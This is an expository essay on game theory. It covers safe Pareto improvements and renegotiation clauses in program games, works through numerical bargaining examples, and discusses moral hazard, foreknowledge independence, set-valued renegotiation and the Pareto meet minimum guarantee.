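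The natural way for an agent to guard against hard bargaining by participants is to join only if their demands stay the same. Algorithm 1 has this protection built in, because line 2 runs each default on the other default and neither receives a clause as input. A separate problem is that a player might still choose a more demanding default because it expects a clash to be less harmful.

That protection doesn't work against parties who stay out, such as Bobbesia in the example above, because they don't need the agent's consent to anything. Proposition 2 handles this risk by assuming that players don't believe others use programs like Bobbesia's.

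Proposition 2 holds for any renegotiation function, so two players can satisfy all its conditions and still have clauses that make incompatible proposals.

### Would anyone punish a clause?

The case for adding the clause therefore depends largely on whether the no-punishment assumption is believable. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players have no reason to respond differently to two programs that treat them the same way. Against an opponent without a clause, *r*₁ and *d*₁ take the same action. If Bobbesia does best by accepting an even split from Aliceland's default, it also does best by accepting one from the same default with a clause attached. Punishing the clause would reduce Bobbesia's own payoff from 50 to −50.

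The agenda's second argument addresses opponents who bargain harder because the fallback makes a clash less frightening. Suppose Aliceland offers the fallback only if Bobbesia doesn't bargain harder against countries with clauses. If Bobbesia bargains harder anyway, it loses the fallback and so its reason for bargaining harder.

The formal assumption requires certainty, but a player can have some doubts and still prefer the clause. Let *s* be the probability that the other side punishes clauses, and *l* the loss if it does. Adding the clause is worth *qg* − *sl*. In the Costly War example, Aliceland gains 100 if a fair lottery replaces a war and loses 100 if Bobbesia turns an even split into a war, so the clause is worth adding whenever *q* is greater than *s*. In the Scheduling Game, a first person whose default is "always Slot 1" gains 1 from a matching clause that sends a clash to Slot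 3, but loses 3 if the opponent submits the yielding program without a clause. A clash with matching clauses therefore has to be more than three times as likely as the punishment. These doubts matter most when clauses are rare, because *q* is then small.

### Judging the other side by coarse signs

DiGiovanni credits James Faville and Lukas Finnveden with the objection that this argument assumes agents set their demands using detailed information about each other, such as the exact default inside the other program. They might instead use coarser information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that doesn't use them might then bargain harder against every agent that does.

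An example with invented numbers shows how this could be worthwhile. Suppose Bobbesia's program checks only whether Aliceland has a clause. It can accept an even split, worth 50, or demand everything, which gets 100 if Aliceland gives way and −50 if Aliceland holds firm. If Aliceland holds firm with probability *h*, the demand has an expected value of 100(1 − *h*) − 50*h*, which is more than 50 when *h* is below one third. Now suppose Bobbesia believes that 40% of countries without clauses hold firm but only 20% of countries with clauses do, because conciliatory countries are more likely to write them. Demanding everything then has an expected value of 40 against a country without a clause and 70 against a country with one. Bobbesia therefore accepts the even split if Aliceland has no clause and demands everything if it has one.

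Here Bobbesia expects to gain from treating clauses differently, so the argument that punishment is pointless doesn't apply. A firm Aliceland is worse off with a clause, because it gets a war instead of an even split. If firm countries drop their clauses for this reason, the countries that keep them will be softer on average, and having a clause will become a more accurate sign of softness. But if nearly all countries have clauses, a clause is little evidence of softness. The objection therefore seems most serious early on, when few parties have adopted the scheme.

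Bobbesia could avoid the war with a firm Aliceland by reading Aliceland's default, which a program game allows. Faville and Finnveden explain that it might not do so because agents fear exploitation if their demands depend on the fine details of the other side's default. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes this fear using the game of Chicken. (An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best under its initial beliefs, whatever it learns later.) A player who dares only when the other swerves avoids every crash, but an opponent who learns of this plan can dare and make that player swerve. An opponent has fewer ways to manipulate a program that looks only for a clause than one that responds to every line of the opponent's default.

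Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, commented on Soto's essay that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent would punish it for having learned something, and would lose by punishing it. Soto replied that the hard part is deciding whether to let one's actions depend on the information. More dependence allows better responses in some situations but invites exploitation in others, and no rule gives the right answer for all initial beliefs. If Soto is right, one can't assume that all very capable agents will read each other's defaults closely, and some may judge by coarse signs.

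DiGiovanni lists the objection among the questions the agenda still has to study, and doesn't answer it. (Finnveden has separately objected to the stronger assumption behind the minimum-payoff guarantee.) Making the fallback conditional on good behaviour doesn't seem to help, because the Bobbesia in this example never wanted the fallback. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that surrogate goals don't rely on these assumptions about beliefs, which might make them a better route if the assumptions prove dubious.

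### Independent and correlated choices

The proof of Proposition 2 also compares *r*₁ and *d*₁ under the same beliefs about player 2, which is correct if the players choose their programs independently. But two AI systems with similar training, or two governments with similar advisers, may reason similarly, in which case one agent's decision to add a clause is evidence about what the other has decided. The result requires each agent either to regard this evidence as negligible or to ignore it. An agent that follows causal decision theory ignores it, because it evaluates acts only by their effects.

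For an agent that does treat its own choice as evidence about the other side's, correlation can strengthen the case for the clause. Suppose Aliceland is 90% sure that Bobbesia will give way to its ultimatum, so that the ultimatum without a clause is worth 85. If Aliceland adds no clause, it expects none from Bobbesia. If it adds one, it thinks there is an 80% chance that a clashing ultimatum from Bobbesia would include a matching clause. With a fair lottery as the fallback, a clash is then worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30, and the ultimatum is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93. Aliceland therefore strictly prefers to add the clause and doesn't need a tie-breaking rule.

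When two exact copies play a symmetric game, the collective claim implies the individual one. Both submit the same program, so each is choosing whether both or neither will have the clause. Proposition 1 settles that choice as long as the default stays the same, and neither copy can be punished by an opponent without a clause. Exact copies would also have less use for a clause, since each could foresee that the other would answer its ultimatum with the same ultimatum.

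Correlation can also give an agent a reason to leave the clause out. Suppose Aliceland thinks that a country willing to add a clause is also more likely to issue an ultimatum. If Aliceland decides to add one, it lowers its probability that Bobbesia will give way from 0.9 to 0.5. Even if the lottery replaces every clash, the ultimatum is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, compared with 85 without a clause. Adding the clause is still at least as good as leaving it out against each program that Bobbesia might submit. Aliceland prefers to leave it out because adding it is evidence that Bobbesia has submitted an ultimatum.

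DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to depend on independent commitment, but says that this needs a more careful check. The check should cover agents that commit one after another and can influence each other's choices. More speculatively, it should also cover advanced AI systems that might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. Such a system could treat two identical programs differently because the agents that submitted them had different reasons. The no-punishment assumption doesn't exclude this, because it only restricts how programs respond to other programs.

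## Whether a cheaper fallback makes agents demand more

Propositions 1 and 2 take each player's default program as given, but an agent that expects to lose little from a clash may choose a more demanding default. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, as when insured people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

### A demand that becomes worth the risk

Suppose Aliceland is choosing between two demands in the Costly War game. It believes that Bobbesia will always accept an even split and will accept a demand for 80 with probability 0.7. If a clash means war, asking for 80 is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 50 = 41, so Aliceland asks for 50. Now suppose both countries have a clause that replaces war with leaving the territory empty, which is worth 0 to each. Asking for 80 is then worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, so Aliceland asks for 80. If its belief is accurate, the expected payoffs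 are as follows, with Aliceland first:

| Aliceland's demand | A clash means war | A clash means the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 80 | 41, −1 | 56, 14 |

If Aliceland's demand is held fixed at either level, the fallback leaves both countries at least as well off, in line with Proposition 1. But because Aliceland changes its demand, its payoff rises from 50 to 56, Bobbesia's falls from 50 to 14, and a negotiation that always succeeded now fails 30% of the time. Bobbesia would refuse the scheme if refusing would bring Aliceland's demand back to 50.

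A fallback worth 0 gives a country no more than it could get by surrendering the whole territory. In this example, any fallback worth more than −20 to Aliceland changes its demand. The direction of the effect is general, because each extra unit of fallback value raises the expected payoff of a demand by the probability that the demand fails, which helps a risky demand more than a safe one.

The higher demands do more damage when the fallback is more wasteful. If both countries demand everything and the clause leaves the territory empty, each gets 0. If the clause awards the territory by a fair coin toss, each expects 50, the same as from an even split. But the coin toss also removes all restraint, because a country can expect 50 even from a demand that is certain to fail.

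The calculation assumes that Bobbesia's behaviour stays the same. But a less harmful clash also gives Bobbesia less reason to yield. If its probability of accepting fell from 0.7 to 0.6, asking for 80 would be worth only 48, and Aliceland would go back to asking for 50. However, Bobbesia makes demands too, and the fallback gives it the same incentive to ask for more.

### The same problem in employment contracts

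Economists have studied a closely related problem. Earlier work on contracts assumed that the parties could rule out renegotiation. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) model an employer and a worker who can renegotiate after the worker has chosen how hard to work but before anyone sees the result.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. The employer can't observe effort. A good result has probability 0.8 if the worker works hard and 0.4 otherwise, and working hard lowers the worker's utility by 2 units. Suppose the contract gives the worker 3 units after a good result and −2 after a bad one. The worker's expected utility is then 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 − 2 = 0 from working hard and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0 from slacking, so the worker is just willing to work hard.

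Once the worker has made the effort, risky pay no longer serves as an incentive. The employer can offer a fixed wage worth 2 units instead. A worker who has worked hard values this as much as the risky contract, and it costs the employer less because the worker dislikes risk, so both sides are willing to switch. But a worker who foresees the offer can slack and still collect the 2 units.

Fudenberg and Tirole conclude that the employer can't induce high effort with certainty. In equilibrium the worker randomises between high and low effort, and the best contract offers a choice between safe pay, meant for those who slacked, and risky pay, meant for those who worked hard. The result depends on who proposes the new terms. According to Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995) found that the original contract survives a single round of renegotiation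 if the worker makes the offer.

Risky pay has the same function here as war in the Costly War game. Both are wasteful once an earlier choice has been made, but the prospect of them restrains that choice.

A working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics offers a way to restore the incentive. Courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation, so Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, design a contract that makes renegotiation unprofitable. It works as follows:

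1. If the employer proposes new terms, the worker privately sends the contract one of two reports, "status quo" or "renegotiation".
2. The contract tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the worker.
3. After a report of "status quo", the original payments stand. After a report of "renegotiation", the contract becomes better or worse for the worker, depending on the coin.
4. The worker accepts the employer's new terms only if the coin has made the original contract worse.

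The employer's offer therefore succeeds only when the worker has drawn the bad version of the contract, and otherwise the employer has to honour the good version. This makes any offer too expensive, so in equilibrium the employer makes none and the worker works hard with certainty. The reports and the coin must stay private while the employer decides what to offer, or the employer could tailor the offer to them. They must also become verifiable when the contract pays out. Attar and colleagues show that existing smart-contract tools can meet both requirements.

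Their solution keeps the wasteful outcome in place by deterring the parties from renegotiating it. The equivalent for Aliceland and Bobbesia would be to make war impossible to replace. Aliceland would then still ask for 50, but the countries would fight whenever they misjudged each other. A renegotiation clause is harder to get right because it has to remove the war while keeping the demands the countries would have made under the threat of war.

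### Three conditions on demands

DiGiovanni defines three conditions that express, in different ways, the idea that a scheme does not change what players demand. Each condition applies to a safe Pareto improvement *f* together with the original programs *p* that the players put into it, so the same *f* can meet a condition with one choice of *p* and fail it with another.

Let *D*(*q*) stand for the demands that a program *q* makes. Let *x*ᵢ be the program that player *i* would have chosen if the other players had in fact submitted their original programs without the clause. Let *y*ᵢ be the program that player *i* would have chosen if it had believed that they would do so. The conditions are:

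- *Demand preservation:* *D*(*f*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ)) = *D*(*p*ᵢ) for each player *i*. Adding the clause to a program does not change the program's demands.
- *Participation independence:* demand preservation holds, and *p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for each player *i*. An agent makes the same demands as it would have made had the other side not joined the scheme.
- *Foreknowledge independence:* demand preservation holds, and *p*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for each player *i*. An agent makes the same demands as it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would not join.

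DiGiovanni calls these working definitions and may revise them. The notion of a program's demands, in particular, is not fully precise.

Renegotiation programs satisfy demand preservation by construction, since Algorithm 1 keeps the default's demands. This doesn't prevent moral hazard, which affects the choice of *p*ᵢ itself. Aliceland's program demands 80 with or without its renegotiation clause, but Aliceland chose 80 only because it expected a fallback.

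The difference between *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ is whether one imagines a change in what the other side does or in what the agent expects it to do. The example separates the two:

| What Aliceland expects of Bobbesia | What Bobbesia submits | Aliceland's demand | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matching clause | A matching clause | 80 | 56, 14 |
| A matching clause | No clause | 80 | 41, −1 |
| No clause | No clause | 50 | 50, 50 |

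When Aliceland expects a matching clause, it asks for 80 whether or not Bobbesia turns out to have one, so it satisfies participation independence. But it would have asked for 50 if it had known that Bobbesia would have no clause, so it violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni gives a similar case, in which an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would not participate.

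In a program game, participation independence holds automatically. The players submit their programs simultaneously, so Aliceland's choice can depend on its beliefs about Bobbesia but not on what Bobbesia actually submits. If Bobbesia had left out its clause and Aliceland's beliefs had stayed the same, Aliceland would have written the same program. Hence *x*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ, whatever the original programs are.

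This no longer holds if Bobbesia reveals its program first. Aliceland can then ask for 80 if it sees a clause and 50 if it does not, which violates both participation and foreknowledge independence. Bobbesia gets 14 by joining and 50 by staying out, so it stays out.

### Which condition should the other side insist on?

If Aliceland satisfies participation independence, Bobbesia faces the same demand whether it joins or refuses, so joining can't weaken its bargaining position. In the example, Bobbesia faces a demand for 80 either way, and gets 14 with a clause but −1 without one. DiGiovanni says that in the simultaneous setting, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to prefer the scheme.

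But Bobbesia would have done even better if nobody had thought of renegotiation clauses, because it would then have got 50. Participation independence gives Bobbesia a reason to add a clause once Aliceland has chosen its demand, but it doesn't protect Bobbesia against Aliceland choosing a higher demand.

Foreknowledge independence does give that protection. DiGiovanni is less sure of the precise argument for requiring it, but reports that some researchers on safe Pareto improvements consider it important. One attraction is that it limits the harm if the other side never joins. Efforts to reduce conflict can backfire by raising an agent's demands, which makes clashes more likely, or by lowering them, which makes the agent easier to exploit. An agent that satisfies foreknowledge independence treats outsiders as it would have without the scheme.

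In the example, if Aliceland expects a clause and Bobbesia has none, this harm reduces the expected payoffs from (50, 50) to (41, −1). Aliceland need not be certain of a clause to take the risk. If it thinks a matching clause has probability *m*, independently of whether Bobbesia accepts the demand, its expected payoff from asking for 80 is 41 + 15*m*, which is more than 50 whenever *m* is above 0.6. At *m* = 0.7, Aliceland asks for 80, and the chance of war rises from zero without the scheme to 9%.

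An agent can satisfy foreknowledge independence without special effort if its best demand is the same with or without the fallback. Suppose Aliceland thinks Bobbesia would accept a demand for 80 with probability 85%. The demand would be worth 60.5 with war as the alternative, so Aliceland would make it even without the fallback. The fallback raises Aliceland's expected payoff to 68 and Bobbesia's from 9.5 to 17. With these two demands to choose from, the fallback changes Aliceland's choice only if the probability of acceptance is between 62.5% and about 77%. If an agent can adjust its demand by small amounts, the fallback will usually give it some reason to raise the demand a little.

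Bobbesia would also find it hard to check whether Aliceland satisfies the condition. Bobbesia can learn from Aliceland's code what the program demands, including how it would respond to other programs, but not what Aliceland would have written if it had expected no clause.

Bobbesia could try to discourage high demands by writing its clause to offer the fallback for a clash over 60 but not for a clash over 80. If Aliceland knew this in advance, it would go back to asking for 50. But the countries may disagree about which demands are excessive, and safe Pareto improvements are attractive partly because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. Bobbesia would also have a reason to drop the restriction. If it chooses independently, its clause can't influence Aliceland's demand, and against a demand for 80 the restriction only lowers Bobbesia's payoff from 14 to −1. The employer in Fudenberg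 and Tirole's model faces the same temptation once the worker has chosen how hard to work.

### Kovařík's objection

In the delegation setting, Oesterheld and Conitzer use the representatives' instructions to guard against higher demands. In an example with two countries, the principals tell their representatives not to raise a military, and to treat a clash without one as being as bad as war. With such instructions in the Costly War game, Aliceland's representative would still count a clash as −50, even though the fallback is worth 0. It would compare 41 with 50 and ask for 50.

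Although the guard controls the representative, the principal still chooses which one to send. The game theorist Vojtěch Kovařík, whose work DiGiovanni cites in connection with foreknowledge independence, objects that the scheme is realistic only if principals and representatives act as if it did not exist when they are outside the situation it covers. In his ideal case, the representatives have already left with binding instructions when a fairy nobody had heard of appears and offers to replace the worst outcomes. The fairy has to be unknown because people who know about it adapt to its offer.

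Kovařík illustrates this with a merchant's caravan and a group of bandits. The caravan carries goods worth $10, and each side needs $1 for food. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, $2 worth of goods is lost in the commotion and the two sides split the rest. If it resists, the goods are destroyed and both sides suffer injuries. Under the scheme, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan is supposed to treat them as if they were armed. The caravan's payoff comes first:

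| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whether the caravan resists or gives in, both sides do better if the bandits come unarmed. Before the scheme, the caravan gave in and each side got 3. But a merchant who knows that the bandits will be unarmed does best by telling the caravan to resist, which yields 9, compared with 4 for giving in. The bandits still prefer to come unarmed, because they then get −1 instead of −2 when the caravan resists. This is 4 less than they got before the scheme.

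If the bandits can visibly commit to staying out of the scheme, they will, because the caravan then has to give in. This is the same reaction as Bobbesia's refusal. In one variation, Kovařík replaces the bandits with rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and leave once the merchant stops paying. The merchant then gives up the route and gets 0, and the rangers take another job and get 1, when each side could have had 3.

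The change in behaviour need not be deliberate. A principal might gradually come to favour tougher representatives because clashes have become less harmful, without deciding to exploit the scheme. If tough representatives do better, they may also become more common. Kovařík accepts that safe Pareto improvements can still work in some cases. If the caravan and the bandits meet indefinitely, for example, the bandits can keep the merchant giving in by threatening to bring their weapons back.

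Oesterheld accepts the logic of the objection and says that people working on the idea already knew it was important. The disagreement is about how often the extra assumption fails. Oesterheld agrees that the assumption would be a problem for someone who plans to hand their affairs to an AI system in 20 years and, in the meantime, makes many decisions differently because they know the AI will have a surrogate goal. But Oesterheld thinks the assumption plausibly holds in some cases, such as an isolated interaction or an agent that modifies its own goals immediately, so that the new goals guide everything it does afterwards.

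In one of Oesterheld's examples, two parties send lawyers to negotiate, and each signs a contract to pay its lawyer only in proportion to how well the lawyer does in the substitute game, where a harmless clash counts as a costly one. Even if the lawyers know that their clients don't mind the harmless clash, they still have a reason to avoid it. Begging a lawyer never to give in will have little effect, because the lawyer's pay depends on ignoring the request. A client could hire a more aggressive lawyer, but Oesterheld doubts that it is easy to tell how aggressive a lawyer is.

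Kovařík replied that people may be better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, but conceded that the approach might work for rare, one-off events. The lawyers' contract seems to solve the problem for a negotiator who is already in place. It works much less well for AI systems, because developers choose their training long before any negotiation and can make them tougher in many ways that no contract covers.

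The order of decisions may therefore matter. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent that adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands has no reason to inflate its demands, because it will lose something if others carry out threats against that goal. An agent that chooses its demands first does not yet have that stake. Other parties might refuse to deal with an agent that chose its demands first if they insist on foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni (2026) still treats this refusal as a possibility in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, a work plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk published in November. It is still unclear whether other parties need foreknowledge independence or whether participation independence is enough.

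## Agreeing on a fallback by proposing sets of outcomes

Even if both sides add a clause and neither raises its demands, they still get the costly outcome if they name different fallbacks.

### Two lotteries for the same territory

This can happen, for example, with the rival lotteries that Macé and colleagues describe, one matching the likely course of the war and the other a fair coin toss.

Suppose the winner of a war takes the whole territory, worth 100, and fighting costs each country 100. With even odds, war is worth −50 to each, as in the Costly War game. But if Aliceland would win 80% of the time, war is worth −20 to Aliceland and −80 to Bobbesia. If their demands clash, their clauses lead to these payoffs, with Aliceland first:

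| | Bobbesia names the 80% lottery | Bobbesia names the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland names the 80% lottery** | 80, 20 | −20, −80 |
| **Aliceland names the coin toss** | −20, −80 | 50, 50 |

Both countries much prefer either lottery to war. But Aliceland does best to name the 80% lottery if it thinks Bobbesia is more than about 41% likely to name it too. Bobbesia does best to name the coin toss if it thinks Aliceland is more than about 43% likely to name it too. If both are that hopeful, they name different lotteries and go to war, for the same reason that their demands clashed in the first place.

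Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of choosing among safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) the SPI selection problem. In their example of two countries that claim the same desert, a second SPI might let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever the demands clash. Aliceland would prefer this SPI, while Bobbesia would prefer the first. A player may also not know which SPI it prefers. If one mostly improves the war outcome and another mostly improves the other outcomes, the player needs to estimate how likely each outcome is, and SPIs were supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

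They suggest that a player can still benefit by being very compliant, which means accepting whatever improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is available. A compliant Bobbesia would accept the 80% lottery and get 20, which is 100 more than war but 30 less than the coin toss. They also suggest that players may settle on a natural choice, such as a symmetric improvement in a symmetric game. But the war over the territory isn't symmetric, and either lottery could arguably be the natural choice.

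Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for finding the improvement that scores highest on a chosen objective, but the players would still have to agree on the objective. The 80% lottery maximizes the smaller of the two countries' gains over war, because each country gains 100, while the coin toss maximizes the smaller final payoff.

### Algorithm 2

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each player propose a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of a single one. They call the method conditional set-valued renegotiation. In plain words, each player's program runs as follows:

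```
Input: the other player's program
1  if the other program also uses set-valued renegotiation:
2      â = the actions the two defaults take against each other
3      I = the outcomes that are in both players' renegotiation sets
4      if I is not empty:
5          â = the outcome that the selection function picks from I
6      play own part of â
7  else:
8      run own default on the other program and play the result
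```

Lines 1, 2 and 8 work as they do in Algorithm 1. Line 3 is new. Each player has a set-valued renegotiation function, *RN*, which takes the default outcome *â* and the other player's *RN* as inputs. It returns the player's renegotiation set, which contains the fallbacks the player declares acceptable. Every outcome in the set must give each player at least as much as *â*. The overlap of the two sets is the agreement set, *I*.

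If the sets overlap, the selection function picks one outcome from the agreement set, and both players carry it out. This outcome must be efficient within the agreement set, but it need not be efficient in the game as a whole, because the players may have left a better outcome out of their sets. If the sets don't overlap, *â* stays as it was in line 2, and the players get the outcome of their defaults.

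Each renegotiation set must also be closed, meaning it includes its boundary. This excludes a set such as "any share below 50", which has no largest share for the selection function to pick.

### Why a set does better than a single proposal

In the Scheduling Game, suppose the defaults clash and the first person doesn't know how flexible the second person is. The second person may accept only Slots 2 and 3, or may accept all three slots. The first person's payoffs are:

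| The first person accepts | The second accepts Slots 2 and 3 | The second accepts all three |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 only | 0 | 3 |
| Slot 3 only | 1 | 1 |
| Slots 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the first person names only Slot 1, they risk a missed meeting, and if they name only Slot 3, they give up the chance of a payoff of 3. Accepting both slots avoids both problems. When the second person is flexible, the agreement set contains Slots 1 and 3, and the selection function has to pick Slot 1 because it is better for the first person and no worse for the second. If the second person is flexible with probability *q*, accepting both slots gives the first person an expected payoff of 1 + 2*q*, compared with 3*q* for Slot 1 alone and 1 for Slot 3 alone.

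If the second person reasons the same way and accepts Slots 2 and 3, they meet at Slot 3. They would have failed to agree if one had proposed only Slot 1 and the other only Slot 2.

Proposing sets can also help the two countries with rival lotteries agree, but only if they accept some waste. If Aliceland accepts only lotteries that give it at least an 80% chance, and Bobbesia only those that give Aliceland at most 50%, their sets don't overlap. Macé and colleagues illustrate a more useful kind of set, which contains every outcome that gives the other side no more than some limit. Let Aliceland accept any improvement on war that gives Bobbesia at most 20, and let Bobbesia accept any that gives Aliceland at most 50. The agreement set then has a single efficient outcome, (50, 20). A lottery can achieve this by awarding the territory to Aliceland half the time, to Bobbesia a fifth of the time,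 and otherwise to nobody.

The countries lose 30 units compared with a full division, but Aliceland gains 70 and Bobbesia gains 100 compared with war. Neither had to accept the other's idea of fair odds.

### Why the set has to depend on the other side's

A player with a fixed set can end up worse off by making it larger. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with an example in which the first player considers adding a modest outcome, worth 1 to each player, to a more ambitious set.

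Suppose the fallbacks in the Scheduling Game can include lotteries. The first person bargains hard and accepts only outcomes that give the second person at most 2/3. The second person is either strict and accepts only Slots 2 and 3, or lenient and accepts any outcome that gives the first person at most 2.

The first person's set doesn't overlap with the strict set, so the two people miss the meeting. With the lenient set, the best outcome in the overlap is a gamble in which they meet at Slot 1 two thirds of the time and don't meet otherwise. This gamble is worth 2 to the first person and two thirds to the second.

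Now the first person considers adding Slot 3. Against the strict set, this secures a meeting worth 1. Against the lenient set, the agreement set now contains both the gamble and Slot 3. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, since the first person prefers the gamble and the second prefers Slot 3. If the selection function picks Slot 3, the first person loses 1. The first person's payoffs are:

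| The second person's set | Slot 3 left out | Slot 3 always added | Slot 3 added only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With a fixed set, adding Slot 3 is worthwhile only if the second person is more likely to be strict than lenient. The first person can avoid guessing by making the set conditional on the second person's function, which is why *RN* takes the other player's *RN* as an input. The first person's function can compute the outcome the original, smaller set would have produced with the second person's function, and add Slot 3 only if that outcome is worse than meeting in Slot 3.

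The calculation has to use the original set, to avoid the kind of endless loop that Algorithm 1 avoids by running only the defaults.

Conditional sets also let the second person base what they accept on what the first person might offer. A lenient second person could accept the gamble from someone who never offers Slot 3, but withhold it from anyone who might. The first person would then lose the payoff of 2 by being willing to settle for less. Whether a player should add modest outcomes therefore depends on how it expects others to react, and the payoff guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues build on Algorithm 2 requires an assumption about those reactions.

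### Picking one outcome from the agreement set

When the two sides' limits are generous, the selection function may have to choose among several outcomes, none of which is a Pareto improvement on another. Suppose Aliceland accepts any outcome that gives Bobbesia at most 60, and Bobbesia accepts any outcome that gives Aliceland at most 70. Then the agreement set contains every full division from (40, 60) to (70, 30).

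DiGiovanni and colleagues' payoff guarantee requires the selection function to be transitive. Let *S* be an agreement set, sel(*S*) the outcome the function picks from it, and *S*′ a set of outcomes that each give every player at least as much as sel(*S*). A selection function is transitive if the outcome it picks from *S* ∪ *S*′ also gives every player at least as much as sel(*S*).

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this condition. Suppose a rule orders the efficient outcomes in the agreement set by Aliceland's payoff and picks the middle one, or, if there are two in the middle, the one that Bobbesia prefers. From (40, 50), (50, 40) and (60, 30), it picks (50, 40). Now suppose both countries add (60, 40). This is a Pareto improvement on both (50, 40) and (60, 30), so the only efficient outcomes left are (40, 50) and (60, 40). The rule then picks (40, 50), and Aliceland's payoff falls from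 50 to 40.

Under such a rule, Aliceland has a reason to leave (60, 40) out of its set, even though including it could have helped Aliceland without hurting anyone. A transitive rule removes this particular risk. One such rule ranks all possible outcomes in advance, without ties and with every Pareto improvement above the outcome it improves on, and always picks the highest-ranked outcome available.

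### Does choosing the rule start the dispute again?

Many selection functions are transitive, and they can favour different players. In the example with limits of 60 and 70, a function that always picks Aliceland's favourite outcome gives (70, 30), and one that always picks Bobbesia's favourite gives (40, 60). The players also need to use the same function, because the template that line 1 checks for includes a particular one, and two programs with different functions go back to their defaults. The countries therefore seem to have only replaced their dispute over lotteries with one over selection functions.

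DiGiovanni and colleagues answer that players can translate any way of bargaining under one rule into an equivalent way of bargaining under another. If the countries switch from Bobbesia's favourite rule to Aliceland's, Bobbesia can lower its limit on Aliceland's payoff from 70 to 40. The best outcome in the agreement set is then again (40, 60), and the new rule has to pick it. More generally, any pair of renegotiation functions and any selection function together produce some outcome. If each player's set is replaced with one that contains only that outcome, the agreement set has one member, so every selection function picks it.

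A favourable rule helps less than it seems to, because the other side can counteract it by accepting fewer outcomes. A side can counteract a fair rule in the same way. If Bobbesia accepts every improvement on war and the rule picks the most even division available, Aliceland can still get 80 by refusing anything that gives Bobbesia more than 20.

To argue that players would agree on a rule, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe an extended game:

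1. Each player submits a program for every possible selection function, with the same default in all of them.
2. At the same time, one player, chosen arbitrarily, names a selection function.
3. The other players then each name one in turn.
4. If all have named the same function, the programs written for it run. Otherwise, the defaults run.

Since the players can reach the same outcomes under every rule, DiGiovanni and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that they expect the same distribution of outcomes whichever rule they agree on. If so, the later players have no reason to reject the rule the first player named. They would still have to coordinate on a rule, as they do on a programming language, but they would have no conflict of interest in choosing one.

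However, players may not reach the same outcomes under every rule, even though they can. Macé and colleagues explicitly add the assumption that a player doesn't expect the choice of rule to affect how aggressively others bargain. Their reason is that a player who would do badly under some rule can choose its renegotiation set to prevent this.

This is plausible for players who care only about outcomes and adjust their sets fully. But suppose Bobbesia thinks there is a 10% chance that Aliceland would treat a rule in its favour as a sign that Bobbesia ought to yield, and would lower its limit on Bobbesia's payoff from 60 to 30. Bobbesia can then expect at most 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57 under Aliceland's favourite rule, so it is no longer indifferent if it expects 60 under its own. If Aliceland were certain to react this way, Bobbesia would lose 30, as much as it loses by accepting the 80% lottery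 instead of the coin toss.

The order of moves in the extended game limits the damage. If Aliceland has already named its favourite rule, Bobbesia can accept and get about 57, or name another rule and get −80 from the war. Bobbesia's strong reason to accept comes from choosing second, and it would apply even if the translation argument were wrong. If the countries named rules simultaneously, each could again hold out for its own, and a difference of 3 units could lead to war.

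Even if the assumption holds exactly, the translation argument only moves the conflict to the choice of renegotiation sets. Under any rule, Aliceland can submit a set containing only (70, 30) and Bobbesia one containing only (40, 60). These sets don't overlap, so the countries fight. To prevent this, each country needs a reason to include some outcome that the other will also include.

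## The minimum payoff the clause is meant to guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that each country add certain outcomes to its renegotiation set. These outcomes are better than war for both countries but give the other side no more than it could have had by surrendering. If both countries add them, their sets overlap and each is guaranteed a minimum payoff. However, the argument that a self-interested country would add them has a flaw, and the authors have not yet published a proof that fixes it.

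### The worst efficient outcome for each player

The minimum is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), a name that DiGiovanni and colleagues take from the economist Matthew Rabin. To find it, take each player separately and look for the lowest payoff that the player gets in any efficient outcome:

PMMᵢ = min { *u*ᵢ(*a*) : *a* is efficient }

In the Scheduling Game, meeting at Slot 1 and meeting at Slot 2 are both efficient, with payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each person's lower payoff across these two outcomes is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1), which is what they get by meeting at Slot 3.

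In the Costly War game, every full division of the territory is efficient. Of these divisions, the worst for each country is the one where the other takes everything, so the PMM is (0, 0). Each country gets the same payoff as if it had conceded everything. They could achieve this by leaving the territory empty. If that were impossible, they could toss a coin between an even split and war, giving each an expected payoff of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 0.

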